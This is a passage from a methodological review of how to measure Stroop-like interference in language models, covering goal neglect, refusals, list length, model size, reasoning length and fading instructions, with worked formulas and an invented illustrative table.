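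Gemma 2 27B failed in another way. It began each sequence with mostly 2-back answers but gave more 1-back answers from about halfway. When Hu and Lewis replaced its earlier answers with 1-back answers, it gave even more of them afterwards. Its average score therefore combined a mostly correct start with a later drift towards 1-back answers, a pattern that a fixed memory limit would not explain.

Some of the 1-back answers may still reflect a pull towards the most recent letter rather than a misunderstanding. When the models had to recite the last few letters before each decision, even the weakest improved greatly. Hu and Lewis point out that this format describes the task in more detail and lets the model rehearse the letters, so the improvement fits either explanation.

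In another check, borrowed from experiments with people, the model practised on short sequences with feedback until it got two in a row right. Qwen 1.5 14B failed all ten attempts. But Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on the real 3-back task fell from 93 to 62 percent after this practice. A comprehension check can disturb performance, so it is safer to run it in a separate conversation.

Misunderstanding remains hard to rule out in newer work. In *CogBattery*, models wrongly reported a 2-back match for 33 percent of ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7 percent for people. Of 54 models, 32 met the minimal standard of reporting a match reliably more often when there was one than when there wasn't. Only three reached 80 percent accuracy when matches and non-matches counted equally, and all three reasoned before answering.

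Hu and Lewis's method needs an addition to work for the Stroop task. On an incongruent trial, a model that misinterprets the task as word reading gives the same answer as a model that understands the task but reads the word out of habit. Congruent trials cannot distinguish the two because both models would answer correctly. *CogBattery* required above-chance accuracy on congruent Stroop trials as a minimal standard, and 51 of the 54 models met it. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that meeting this standard does not establish comprehension.

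Neutral trials are more informative. Suppose a model reads the word on a fraction r of all trials and otherwise names the colour with accuracy a. With neutral words such as "table",

congruent accuracy = r + (1 − r)a,

neutral accuracy = incongruent accuracy = (1 − r)a.

If a model misunderstands the instruction on some trials and reads the word, its congruency effect equals the share of those trials. A model that does this on 40 percent of trials has an effect of 40 percentage points, even if word and colour never compete. But its accuracy is as low on neutral trials as on incongruent ones, whereas competition from colour words would leave neutral accuracy high. A reading habit strong enough to make the model read even neutral words such as "table" would give the same figures as a misunderstanding, so the researcher should also ask the model what the instruction requires.

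Negative instructions are particularly easy to misunderstand. *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (2022) cites earlier evidence that models often performed the original task when told not to. If a model answers "fonder" after "Do not give the usual ending", it may have missed the word "not". An instruction that names the required word avoids this problem.

### Small models and the demands of the test

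A model may also understand the task but struggle with the form of the test. Developmental psychologists call such difficulties task demands. A child may know the answer but fail because the question is confusing or there is too much to remember. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested whether these demands affect weaker models more than stronger ones.

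Hu and Frank compared a less demanding and a more demanding method of testing each of four abilities, using 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For word prediction, the less demanding method measured the probability of a passage's last word directly, while the more demanding one first asked, "What word is most likely to come next in the following text?" For two kinds of reasoning, the model either chose among fixed options or, in the more demanding method, wrote an answer. The less demanding method generally gave better results, and its advantage, which Hu and Frank call the demand gap, tended to be larger in smaller models. The relationship with size was statistically significant for word prediction, grammar and analogies. In one 7-billion-parameter model tested at ten stages of training, the less demanding method also revealed word prediction and analogical reasoning earlier.

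The relationship was not significant for the ability closest to an interference task. In one problem, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat is $3, but the correct answer is $1.50. Larger models strongly preferred the tempting answers to such problems. Small models slightly preferred the correct answers, but mostly gave neither answer when they wrote freely. A forced choice between two answers can therefore make a small model look better at resisting a habit than it is.

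These results complicate comparisons of interference across model sizes. For example, the nine largest models in *CogBattery* came much closer to people on the Stroop task than the full set did. Larger models may have better control, or they may just be better at a written version of a colour task. To help separate these explanations, a researcher could give the same items in an easier format, such as one that prefills the start of the answer. If interference shrinks mainly in small models, the original format probably caused part of it.

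Misperception is easier to detect. The researcher can show an incongruent item and ask separately for the word and its ink colour, or for the word and its colour label in a text-only version. If the model names the ink of "table" correctly but answers "red" whenever the word is "red", poor colour vision is an unlikely explanation.

### Doubtful instructions and familiar tests

A model that understands "End the sentence with 'heavy'" may still conclude that the user meant "fonder". Models made errors of this kind, which Jang and colleagues call input distrust, on ReasoningTrap. The model's comments can reveal the problem, for instance if it writes that the user has probably misremembered the proverb. If the model answers with only one word, the error can't be distinguished from an intrusion.

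The simplest check is to run every prompt with and without a sentence confirming that the requested word is intentional. If the model already treats the word as intentional, the sentence should make little difference. But the sentence may also strengthen the instruction relative to the habit, so an improvement alone does not prove that the model had treated the word as a mistake. A second check uses odd endings without a proverb, such as "The painter sketched the" with "policy" as the instructed word. If the model replaces "policy" with a more sensible word here too, the proverb is not the main cause of the replacements.

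When a model recognises a published test such as Memo Trap from its training data, the test usually understates interference. Hu and Frank considered this risk minor in their own experiment because they compared two methods on the same items and had no strong reason to expect prior exposure to favour one of them. This reasoning does not apply to the congruency effect. A model could learn the surprising answer to a published incongruent item, whereas it would get the congruent item right anyway, so exposure should help incongruent trials most and make the effect look smaller.

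*CogBattery* did not test whether its published materials were in the models' training data, although they may have been. To check, a researcher can write new items with the same prior strength as the published ones and compare the congruency effects for the two sets. Asking the model whether it knows the test is less useful, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet has named the Stroop paradigm and still failed the task.

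### Counting refusals separately

Refusals can distort the congruency effect if a model refuses more often in one condition than in another. Models rarely have reason to refuse a proverb, but they do have reason to refuse the racist texts in Memo Trap and tests of social stereotypes. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (Cohen and Kincaid, 2026) separates refusals from errors in a version of the Implicit Association Test, which measures how strongly people link pairs of concepts.

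In the gender and career test, the model had to sort words into one of two pairs. For a career word such as "salary", the congruent choice was between "Male + Career" and "Female + Family", and the incongruent choice was between "Female + Career" and "Male + Family". The correct answer was always the pair containing "Career", so gender was irrelevant, as the written word is in the Stroop task. A second test used science and arts. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each completed 80 congruent and 80 incongruent trials per test, for a total of 960 trials.

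The analysis has two stages. The first estimates the probability that the model gives a valid answer, A or B, and the second uses only valid answers to estimate the probability that the choice is correct. If refusals count as errors, the two combine:

P(correct) = P(valid) × P(correct | valid).

Suppose a model answers correctly on 95 percent of the prompts it accepts, in both conditions, but declines 20 percent of the incongruent ones. Its overall accuracy is 95 percent on congruent prompts and 0.8 × 95, or 76 percent, on incongruent ones. The apparent congruency effect of 19 points comes entirely from refusals. Cohen and Kincaid measure the effect among valid answers instead:

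ΔP = P(correct | valid, congruent) − P(correct | valid, incongruent).

Claude Sonnet 4 had an effect of 8.6 percentage points in the career test (95 percent interval 2.6 to 17.3) and 2.0 points in the science test. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a small effect of 1.7 points in the career test only, and GPT-5 had no detectable effect in either. Invalid answers were no more common in incongruent trials than in congruent ones, so they could not have produced these differences.

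The estimated rates of valid answers for GPT-5 were all above 98 percent, but the raw rate was 93.8 percent (75 of 80 trials) in every condition. The estimates are probably higher because they describe a typical word, while the invalid answers were concentrated on a few unusual words. Averaging over the estimated spread between words lowers an estimate of 98.4 percent to about 93 percent. The interference estimates may also describe a typical word, so researchers should report raw rates beside them.

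Leaving out refusals can also bias ΔP. If a model refuses the incongruent items on which the habit is strongest, the remaining items are easier and ΔP understates the interference. The bias was probably small here because so few answers were invalid. A researcher who finds many refusals should compare only the items that get valid answers in both the congruent and incongruent conditions.

Safety training can affect measures of effort as well as answers. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, counted the tokens that models used while reasoning about similar pairings. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 used more tokens for pairings that went against common associations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the reverse in the race and gender tests, which Lee and Lai attribute to its safety mechanisms. If a model writes at length about whether a stereotype is acceptable,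 its token count will make the stereotypical pairing look harder.

### Losing the goal or losing the competition

In goal neglect, people fail to act on a requirement they know, as though it "slips the subject's mind" (Duncan, Emslie and colleagues, 1996, *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*). In their experiments, this was extremely common after frontal lobe damage, but some healthy people showed it too. It tended to happen when a task was new, imposed several requirements at once and gave little feedback on errors. *Binet's Error* describes one of Duncan's tasks, in which people watch a rapid series of paired letters and digits, report only the letters on one side, and switch sides at a cue. They often fail to follow these instructions even after passing strict tests of whether they understand and remember them.

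Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012), in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, tested whether people knew a task's rules before and after performing it. Their 88 participants learned five rules for each of two computer tasks, and the experimenters questioned and corrected them until they could state every rule. A rule counted as neglected if the person then responded correctly on fewer than 25 percent of the relevant trials. This happened for 28 percent of the rules. In 65 percent of these cases, the person could still state the rule at the end. The remaining cases may have been ordinary forgetting.

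Neglect depends on how complicated the instructions are, even when some of them never apply. *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour* (Bhandari and Duncan, 2014) describes an experiment from 2008 in which two groups responded to digits surrounded by coloured shapes. One group had also learned rules for digits without shapes, but knew that no such digits would appear. That group neglected the rules for shapes much more often. In their own experiments, Bhandari and Duncan found that extra rules increased neglect only when they belonged to the same part of the task, and that the neglect developed over the first few trials.

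Kane and Engle (2003) applied the idea to the Stroop task. Hood, Charbonneau and Hutchison (2022) explain in *Once Established, Goal Reminders Provide Long-Lasting and Cumulative Benefits* that Kane and Engle proposed two sources of Stroop effects. People who lose the goal read the word, which mainly causes errors. Even those who keep it must resolve the competition between word and colour, which mainly slows them down. When most trials are congruent, reading usually gives the right answer and little in the list reminds people to name the colour. It was mainly in these lists that people with low working memory capacity did worse than others. The difference was weaker and less consistent when most trials were incongruent, presumably because each conflict served as a reminder.

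Other results suggest that the goal plays a role. *Facilitating Goal-Oriented Behaviour in the Stroop Task* cites an experiment by De Jong and colleagues in which interference was no longer statistically significant when the next word appeared 200 milliseconds after each response instead of the more usual 2,000. The words conflicted with the colours as before, but people had less time to lose focus.

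Hood and colleagues tested the effect of reminding students of the goal by having them say aloud, every 24 trials, either "name the color not the word" or an irrelevant sentence about their psychology class. The reminder removed the link between working memory capacity and Stroop effects when each student said only one kind of sentence, but it had no consistent benefit when the same students said both.

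Response times cannot separate the two sources in a language model, but asking for the rule can help. Asking a person to state the rule also reminds them of it. With a model, the researcher can avoid this by copying the conversation just before an incongruent trial, then asking for the rule in one copy and presenting the trial in the other. If the model makes an error, the researcher can ask for the rule again in a further copy that includes the error. A model that states the rule correctly both times but breaks it on the trial shows the outward signs of goal neglect.

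This evidence is weaker than it would be for a person, because the model may copy the instruction, which is still in its context. A better test is to have the model apply the rule, with a question such as "If the word is 'table' and the ink is green, what should the answer be?" Even a correct answer does not show whether the model lost the goal during the task or the habitual completion outcompeted the instructed one, since the model could answer correctly in both cases.

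Neutral trials and prior strength can help separate a lost goal from interference. If the goal has stopped influencing the output, the model should revert to its usual task even on neutral trials, and it should follow weak habits almost as often as strong ones. If the instruction still influences the output but a habit sometimes overrides it, the model should stay accurate on neutral trials and make more errors as prior strength increases. In a long conversation, a lost goal should also cause runs of errors, like those of Gemma 2 27B in the 2-back task. However, Gemma's earlier mistakes made later ones more likely, so a run can also develop because the model is imitating its own answers.

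Two experiments with people suggest further tests. A researcher could repeat the instruction every few trials and compare the effect with that of repeating an irrelevant sentence of the same length, as Hood and colleagues did. Repetition might also strengthen the instruction against the habitual completion, so this comparison needs the neutral trials too. Alternatively, the prompt could include extra rules that never apply. If they increase errors more than the same amount of irrelevant text does, the result resembles the human one.

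*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models make full use of their abilities in tasks such as arranging blocks. Most did not, even though the analysis excluded models that had failed to understand a task. Encouragement in the prompt had only a modest effect. But the tasks did not set an instruction against a habit, so the results are at most a loose parallel to goal neglect.

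### A worked diagnosis

The table gives invented results for three models on 100 congruent, 100 neutral and 100 incongruent proverb prompts. The models answer in free text, and refusals count as errors unless a row is labelled otherwise.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congruent accuracy | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Neutral accuracy | 96% | 58% | 96% |
| Incongruent accuracy | 58% | 58% | 58% |
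| Congruency effect | 40 points | 40 points | 40 points |
| Incongruent prompts declined | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Incongruent prompts answered with the usual ending | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| Incongruent accuracy without refusals | 58% | 58% | 97% |
| Incongruent errors after which the model states the rule correctly | 40 of 42 | 4 of 42 | 41 of 42 |

Model A's results fit interference best. The model follows the instruction when no proverb opposes it, and 40 of its 42 errors are the proverb's usual ending. Interference accounts for 38 points of the effect and facilitation for 2. The model could still be treating the instruction as a mistake, so the next step is to state in every prompt that the requested word is intentional. If accuracy on incongruent prompts then stays near 58 percent and the errors occur mostly with the strongest proverbs, habit is the likely cause.

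Model B has no interference, because its neutral and incongruent accuracy are equal. Its results match the formula's prediction for a model that gives the habitual completion on 40 percent of prompts, whatever the instruction. It can rarely state the rule afterwards, which suggests misunderstanding. If it had stated the rule correctly after 40 of its 42 errors, the same accuracies would have suggested goal neglect.

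Model C answers 60 incongruent prompts and gets 58 right, so it is as accurate on the ones it answers as it is on neutral prompts. Its congruency effect comes from refusals, and the researcher should find out why it declines. If it declined mainly the most familiar proverbs, the refusals could still be hiding some interference.

A real model's errors may have several causes. Suppose a fourth model has the same congruent and incongruent accuracy as these three, never refuses, and gets 78 percent of neutral prompts right. The 20-point gap between congruent and neutral accuracy suggests that it ignores the instruction on about a fifth of all prompts. A competing habit could explain the further 20-point drop on incongruent prompts.

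## Varying list length, model size and reasoning time

A congruency effect measured at only one level of difficulty can be misleading. According to TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*, GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, named 91 percent of conflicting ink colours correctly in lists of five words but only 15 percent in lists of 40. A researcher who saw only the short-list results would think that GPT-4o resisted reading the words nearly as well as people do, while someone who saw only the long-list results might doubt that it could name colours at all. Testing at several levels shows how difficult the task must be before the habit starts to override the instruction, and sometimes why this happens.

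### The forced-response method

In an ordinary Stroop task, people decide when to answer, and they usually wait until they have resolved the conflict. In the forced-response method, the experimenter fixes the moment of the answer and varies how long before it the stimulus appears, which gives a curve of accuracy against processing time. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, summarise the curve that Lee, Sellers and colleagues found in people. For about the first 200 milliseconds, people can only guess. Between 200 and 400 milliseconds, their accuracy rises on congruent trials but falls below chance on incongruent ones. With more time, accuracy on incongruent trials recovers and the congruency effect shrinks.

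Guessing cannot produce a score reliably below chance, so the dip is evidence that the habit is driving the answers. Suppose there are two possible answers. The habit decides the answer on a fraction h of trials, the instruction decides it on a fraction c, and the person guesses on the rest. Then

congruent accuracy = 1/2 + (h + c)/2,

incongruent accuracy = 1/2 + (c − h)/2.

The congruency effect is h, and incongruent accuracy is below 50 percent whenever h is larger than c. The table applies these formulas to invented values.

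| Processing time | h | c | Congruent accuracy | Incongruent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 300 ms | 0.50 | 0.10 | 80% | 30% |
| 600 ms | 0.04 | 0.94 | 99% | 95% |

Accuracy on incongruent trials is lower at 300 milliseconds than at 100, although the person has taken in more of the stimulus by then. The congruency effect is zero, 50 or 4 percentage points depending on when the experimenter asks for the answer.

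### Lists of one to 40 words

Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Supplementary Materials*, summarised a study of list length before PNAS Nexus published it in June 2026 as *Deficient executive control in transformer attention*. They showed GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, images of one to 40 words and asked them to read the words or name their colours. Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, lists the five conditions: colour words in matching inks, colour words in conflicting inks, a mix of both, neutral office words, and strings of Xs.

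Press accounts differ on the longest lists, apparently because some figures come from lists of only conflicting words and others from mixed lists. With only conflicting words, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91 percent at five words to 57 percent at 10, 22 percent at 20 and 15 percent at 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored 76 percent at 20 words, but only 24 percent at 40. The PNAS Nexus press release, *AI fails classic attention test*, gives the same figures for 40 words and adds that accuracy on conflicting items fell to nearly zero in mixed lists. Dolan reports 1 percent for GPT-4o at both 20 and 40 words and 10 percent for Claude at 40. Dolan does not say these lower figures come from mixed lists, but they fit the press release's description of such lists. According to TechRadar, people's accuracy stays at around 95 percent even in tests that last up to an hour.

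Whether 15 or 24 percent is worse than guessing depends on the number of colours, since guessing among five would give 20 percent. The 2025 summary described incongruent accuracy as falling "toward chance levels". The published abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, describes a "near-total performance collapse". The second description suits the mixed lists better. Accuracy of 1 percent is far below chance for any plausible number of colours, so GPT-4o must have been giving wrong answers systematically. Dolan reports that the models had gone back to reading the words.

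One possible explanation is that a model slips into reading at some point in a list and then stays there, because each answer it writes becomes part of the text that it continues. Gemma 2 27B drifted in a similar way on the 2-back task. If the probability of slipping is s at every word and the model never recovers, its expected accuracy on a list of n words is

[(1 − s) + (1 − s)² + … + (1 − s)ⁿ] / n.

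Setting s to 3.1 percent reproduces GPT-4o's score on five words. The table compares the formula's predictions for longer lists with GPT-4o's actual scores on purely conflicting ones.

| Words in the list | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 91% |
| 10 | 84% | 57% |
| 20 | 73% | 22% |
| 40 | 56% | 15% |

The actual decline is much steeper, so a constant risk of error per word cannot explain it. Longer lists must make an error on each word more likely, perhaps from the first word. Scores for each position in the list would show whether accuracy starts low or drops sharply partway through.

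In the other conditions, both models read words almost perfectly at every length. Patel told Dolan that colour naming was also nearly perfect with strings of Xs, so small print, poor colour vision and losing track of the position in the list are unlikely explanations.

However, strings of Xs cannot show whether a model has lost track of the instruction to name the ink colour, because they contain no words to read. Office words are a better check, since a model that has lost track of the instruction would answer "desk" instead of "green". If a model names the ink colours of 40 office words correctly but fails with 40 conflicting colour words, the meaning of the colour words is the likely cause.

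The wording of the instruction can matter as much as the length of the list. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models*, one model named 31.1 percent of ink colours correctly when told to ignore the written word, and 60.0 percent with a shorter prompt that did not mention the word. Mentioning the word may have drawn the model's attention to it. A study that uses one wording for all its lists could therefore find that accuracy collapses at a shorter or longer list length than it would with another wording.

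In January 2025, Patel and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a picture of ten colour words printed in conflicting colours, without any instruction. The model identified the Stroop task and listed each word with a colour, but got only seven of the ten colours right.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues also ran smaller checks on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. TechRadar quotes them as calling the improvements "slight". These models are also more than a year old, and no one appears to have published the same test with the leading models of late 2026.

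A related test that does include current models is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which gave 18 models 544 prompts that people find easy. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single attempt, but on average they succeeded consistently across repeated attempts and close variants for only 85.8 percent of the prompt families. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers. These models might still make mistakes with long lists of coloured words. However, a mistake on the neon sign need not involve a reading habit, and the test has no matched congruent and incongruent lists.

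### Model size as a substitute for time

Wang and colleagues tested whether larger models resolve conflict the way people with more time do. They used 47 vision-language models, which accept images and text. The open models ranged from 1 billion to 110 billion parameters.

The benchmark has seven tasks: a Stroop task, a flanker task, a harder "squared" version of each, and three tasks that mostly use realistic pictures. In one of these, a picture of a car carries the label "This is a truck". The congruent version changes the label to "This is a car" but keeps its style and position, so differences between pictures cannot explain the effect. Another task shows a giraffe in the ocean and asks for the giraffe's natural habitat. Here the roles are reversed, since what the model learned in training supports the correct answer and the picture supports the wrong one.

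The size of the benchmark is unclear. Wang and colleagues give a total of 4,410 items, but their counts for the seven tasks add up to 7,142. The three realistic tasks alone account for 4,410.

| Tasks | Congruent accuracy | Incongruent accuracy | Congruency effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.2% | 56.7% | 28.5 points |
| Squared | 63.4% | 29.7% | 33.7 points |

Nearly all the models did worse on incongruent items. Among the standard tasks, the effect was largest for flanker items and for properties such as shape or mood (43 to 45 points) and smaller for labelled objects (20 to 24 points).

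The formulas for two-choice tasks fit the standard results, with the habit determining 28.5 percent of answers and the instruction about 42 percent. They do not fit the squared results, where the congruent and incongruent accuracies add up to 93.1 percent. The sum must be at least 100 percent when there are two options and errors come only from guessing or from the habit. Something else, such as unusable answers or items with more than two options, must have lowered the scores. The 29.7 percent is therefore not a reliable measure of how often the habit determined the answer.

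Wang and colleagues conclude from how scores change with model size that the number of parameters has a similar effect to processing time in people. In the standard tasks, small models had a large congruency effect, whereas the largest did about equally well on congruent and incongruent trials. In the squared tasks, small models were at chance on both types of trial. Larger ones were above chance on congruent trials and below it on incongruent ones, like people who answer after about 300 milliseconds.

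The design of the squared tasks suggests another explanation for the scores below chance. *Machine Psychophysics* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the benchmark with 108 models and 2,220 trials. In its squared Stroop task, the model sees a coloured word and must choose the option whose meaning matches that word's ink. If the target is "red" in blue ink, the options might be "red" in blue ink and "blue" in red ink. The correct choice is "blue" in red ink, but the other option looks exactly like the target. A model that picked the matching picture would get every such item wrong and every fully congruent item right. If small models see too poorly to match the pictures, this strategy could produce the dip in larger models without any gradual resolution of conflict.

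The squared tasks are still useful for telling strong models apart. Luo and colleagues found that GPT-4o resolved the standard conflicts but not the squared ones, so the standard tasks alone would not have shown its remaining weakness.

As people get more time on a single task, they go from guessing to a dip and then to recovery. No single task in the benchmark shows all three stages in models. The guessing and the dip come from the squared tasks, and the recovery comes from the standard ones. Even the largest models did not fully recover on the squared tasks.

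Models of different sizes also differ in more than the amount of computation they use. A person's reading habit is equally strong at 100 and 600 milliseconds, but a larger model has often had more training, which may have given it a stronger habit. Models of different sizes may also come from different developers and process images differently. In *CogBattery*, which used text, the models' rate of intrusion errors exceeded the human rate by 31.8 to 36.7 percentage points whichever model family Hou and colleagues left out, so the excess at least did not depend on any one developer.

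PaLM's scores on Memo Trap are a better comparison in one respect, because they come from one family of models on one task. As the models get larger, the scores start near chance, fall below it and then partly recover, which looks like the pattern in people as they get more time to respond. But the smallest model may not have known the proverbs, whereas a person who guesses at 100 milliseconds can already read. A proper test would compare models on items for which the habit is equally strong at every size.

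It is also uncertain how much of the conflict in images comes from a reading habit. Wang and colleagues reversed some tasks by asking for the text instead of the object or colour. With labelled objects, 35 of 47 models were clearly better at reading the label than at naming the object, and average accuracy was 82.0 percent for text and 72.1 percent for objects. With coloured words, 37 of 43 models were about equally accurate at reading the word and naming its ink colour, whereas conflicting ink hardly disturbs people's reading. When conflict hurts both tasks equally, confusion about which of two cues to report explains the results as well as a strong habit does.

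List length is another reason not to treat model size as a fixed capacity for resolving conflict, because GPT-4o had the same number of parameters whether it named five colours or 40.

### Longer reasoning

The length of written reasoning resembles processing time more closely than model size does, because it can vary within the same model. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, varied this length in two ways. First, they asked for a certain amount of reasoning, for example by setting a limit of 1,024 or 4,096 tokens or choosing a low, medium or high setting. Second, they collected five answers to each question without specifying a length, and compared the answer with the shortest reasoning to the one with the longest.

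The study's nine main models included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. On tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, which include Memo Trap, reasoning models' accuracy declined little with longer reasoning. More reasoning therefore does not seem to make models more prone to these habits, as larger size once did. But a flat trend doesn't show that the models overcame the habit, because accuracy could be steady at 50 percent or at 95.

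Gema and colleagues did find a decline in accuracy with longer reasoning on new tasks with irrelevant material in the prompt. In one task, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, followed by some statements about probability, and must answer how many fruits you have. The correct answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got almost every question right without reasoning, but only 85 to 90 percent with long reasoning. With five distracting statements in the prompt, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from about 70 percent on its shortest answers to about 30 percent on its longest. When code snippets replaced the statements, Claude Opus 4 fell to about 80 percent, whereas o3 improved with more reasoning.

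A model may write more because it is already confused, so a long wrong answer does not prove that the length caused the error. DeepSeek R1's steep fall appeared only when the model chose the length itself. Claude Opus 4 declined whether or not it chose the length, which is better evidence that long reasoning hurt it.

The distracting statements are not habitual answers, but Gema and colleagues also phrased some questions like famous paradoxes. On these questions, o3 did better when the prompt contained more distracting statements. They suggest that the familiar form leads o3 to treat the question as a hard problem, and that more distracting statements make the form harder to recognise. If so, the interference comes from training, as in ReasoningTrap.

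Results on other tests are just as mixed. In *Inverse IFEval*, thinking raised scores on some types of request and lowered them on others. On ReasoningTrap's altered competition problems, Qwen3-32B did better when Jang and colleagues cut its reasoning short. People in the forced-response task, by contrast, do better with extra milliseconds, which mostly help them use the relevant part of a stimulus. Longer reasoning can help a model in the same way, but it also gives the model more chances to return to a familiar solution.

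### Does reasoning resolve the conflict or avoid it?

Some reasoning models can write and run programs, and TechRadar reports that GPT-5 in Thinking mode can do the Stroop task flawlessly this way. Patel does not accept this as cognitive control. In Dolan's interview, Patel argues that a strategy that avoids having to suppress reading "defeats the purpose of the Stroop task", and says that people can also cheat by blurring their vision or talking themselves through the answers.

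The objection is sound for code. A program can read the colour from the pixel values without processing the word, which leaves no conflict to measure, as if the word were covered with a card. The result still matters to anyone who wants correct answers, but it doesn't show how the model handles competition between word and colour.

Patel makes the same objection to written reasoning, but it is weaker there. A model that writes "word: red, ink: blue" must still name the ink while the word is in view, so the conflict can arise at that step. If the model first writes "ink: red" and then corrects itself, the reasoning contains an intrusion error that does not appear in the final answer. Researchers should therefore score the first ink colour the model gives for each item as well as its final answer. People also use strategies on tests of control, as healthy participants do in the Hayling test,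 and this does not make their scores worthless.

Comparing trial types can help here too. Suppose reasoning raises a model's accuracy from 60 to 90 percent on incongruent trials and from 95 to 97 percent on neutral ones. Most of the gain comes from handling the conflict better. If both types start at 60 percent, there was no interference, and a rise to 90 percent on both means reasoning has made the whole task easier. The researcher should run the test without reasoning, with reasoning but no tools, and with both, and report the three results separately.

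Kelly and colleagues found that reasoning helped far less with visual prompts than with text and symbols, so a model that misperceives an ink colour may reason carefully from the wrong colour.

Patel concedes that more training data would probably let models handle longer lists, but calls this a task-specific skill rather than general control. Researchers could test this claim by training models on long Stroop lists, then testing them on unfamiliar kinds of conflict, such as proverbs or altered riddles. If performance improved there too, the gain would be hard to describe as specific to one task.

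### Earlier text and fading instructions

A longer prompt can cause errors even when training favours none of the possible answers. In proactive interference, information learned earlier disrupts memory for newer information of the same kind. Someone who hears blood pressure readings of 120, 128 and then 125 for a patient might answer 128 when asked for the latest.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested this with long streams of updates. The prompt might list "visual art: Braque", then "visual art: Pollock", and finally "visual art: seascape", mixed with updates to other categories. The model must report the last value in each category. Their main experiment used 46 categories with 3 to 400 updates each, and models with 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters.

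Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. For example, a model that fell from 90 to 80 percent between 10 and 20 updates should fall to about 70 percent at 40. Most wrong answers were earlier values from the same category. Accuracy also fell when Wang and Sun increased the number of competing values without lengthening the prompt, so prompt length alone did not explain the decline. Larger models lost less accuracy, but the maximum length of text a model could accept made no significant difference.

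The decline is unlikely to come from misunderstanding the task, because it remained when models first had to describe the task's goal. Telling them to forget the earlier values barely helped. In people, similar instructions do help, and performance usually levels off after a certain amount of interference.

Wang and Sun drew the values in each category at random from the same list of words, so on average training does not favor "Pollock" over "seascape". The wrong answer "Pollock" competes only because it appeared earlier in the prompt, unlike "fonder" in Memo Trap, which competes without appearing in the prompt at all.

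An instruction can also lose influence as text accumulates after it. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, calculates each new token by attending to the earlier ones in varying degrees. If it attended to all of them equally, an instruction of P tokens followed by t more would receive a share of

P / (P + t).

If a model spread its attention evenly, a 20-token instruction would have half of it after 20 more tokens and 2 percent after 980. Trained models do not spread it evenly, so Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured directly how a prompt's effect fades. Xiang gave small models two different prompts followed by the same human-written text and compared the resulting internal states as the text went on. In trained models, the difference shrank approximately as t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt and α was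 between 0.55 and 0.7 beyond the first layers. At an α of 0.6, the difference after 1,024 tokens is about 8 percent of what it was after 16.

These measurements do not show how often a model disobeys. Even a small internal difference might be enough for the model to choose the right word, and in ordinary use the model's own output helps keep it on task, because 20 correct colour names are a strong hint to name another colour. However, Xiang found that extra attention to the instruction made models follow it more often, though they also began to repeat it. Xiang also cites work by Li and colleagues in which chatbots drifted from an assigned persona within a few rounds of conversation.

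Dilution by new text probably explains little of GPT-4o's fall from 91 to 57 percent when the list grew from five to ten words, because five more colour names add only a few tokens and the image alone may take up hundreds. Competition among the items is more plausible, since a longer list has more inks and colour names that the model could attach to the wrong position. The table gives the errors to expect from each cause in a long list of conflicting words.

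| Cause | Typical wrong answer | Result of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reading habit | The word itself | Some errors even when the item appears alone, but few with office words |
| Interference from other items | The ink colour or word from another position | Fewer errors when Xs replace the other items |
| Faded instruction | The word itself, including office words | Fewer errors when the instruction appears again just before the answer |
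| Imitation of earlier answers | The word itself, in long runs | Fewer errors when the researcher replaces earlier answers with correct ones |

These causes can also combine. The reading habit might override the instruction only when other items have made the ink colour hard to retrieve. This would explain why GPT-4o did well with five conflicting words and with long strings of Xs but badly with long lists of conflicting words.

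Keeping the list length fixed can separate the effect of the reading habit from that of length. The researcher would always show 40 items with the same instruction and place the target, a conflicting colour word, at, say, position 30. The other 39 items would be strings of Xs in one version, office words in another, and conflicting colour words in a third. If the model misnames the target even among the Xs, its reading habit can override the instruction without other words in the list. If it fails only among the colour words, the surrounding items or its answers to them must contribute.

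## Testing for conflict adaptation across trials

Earlier items in a list of coloured words can make later ones harder or easier. After naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, people usually show less interference from the next such word. Psychologists call this conflict adaptation, and many treat it as a sign that people increase their control when a task proves difficult. A language model could show the same pattern for the same reason, or because the earlier trial serves as an example of how to do the task. A useful experiment has to distinguish between these explanations.

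### Computing the effect from four means

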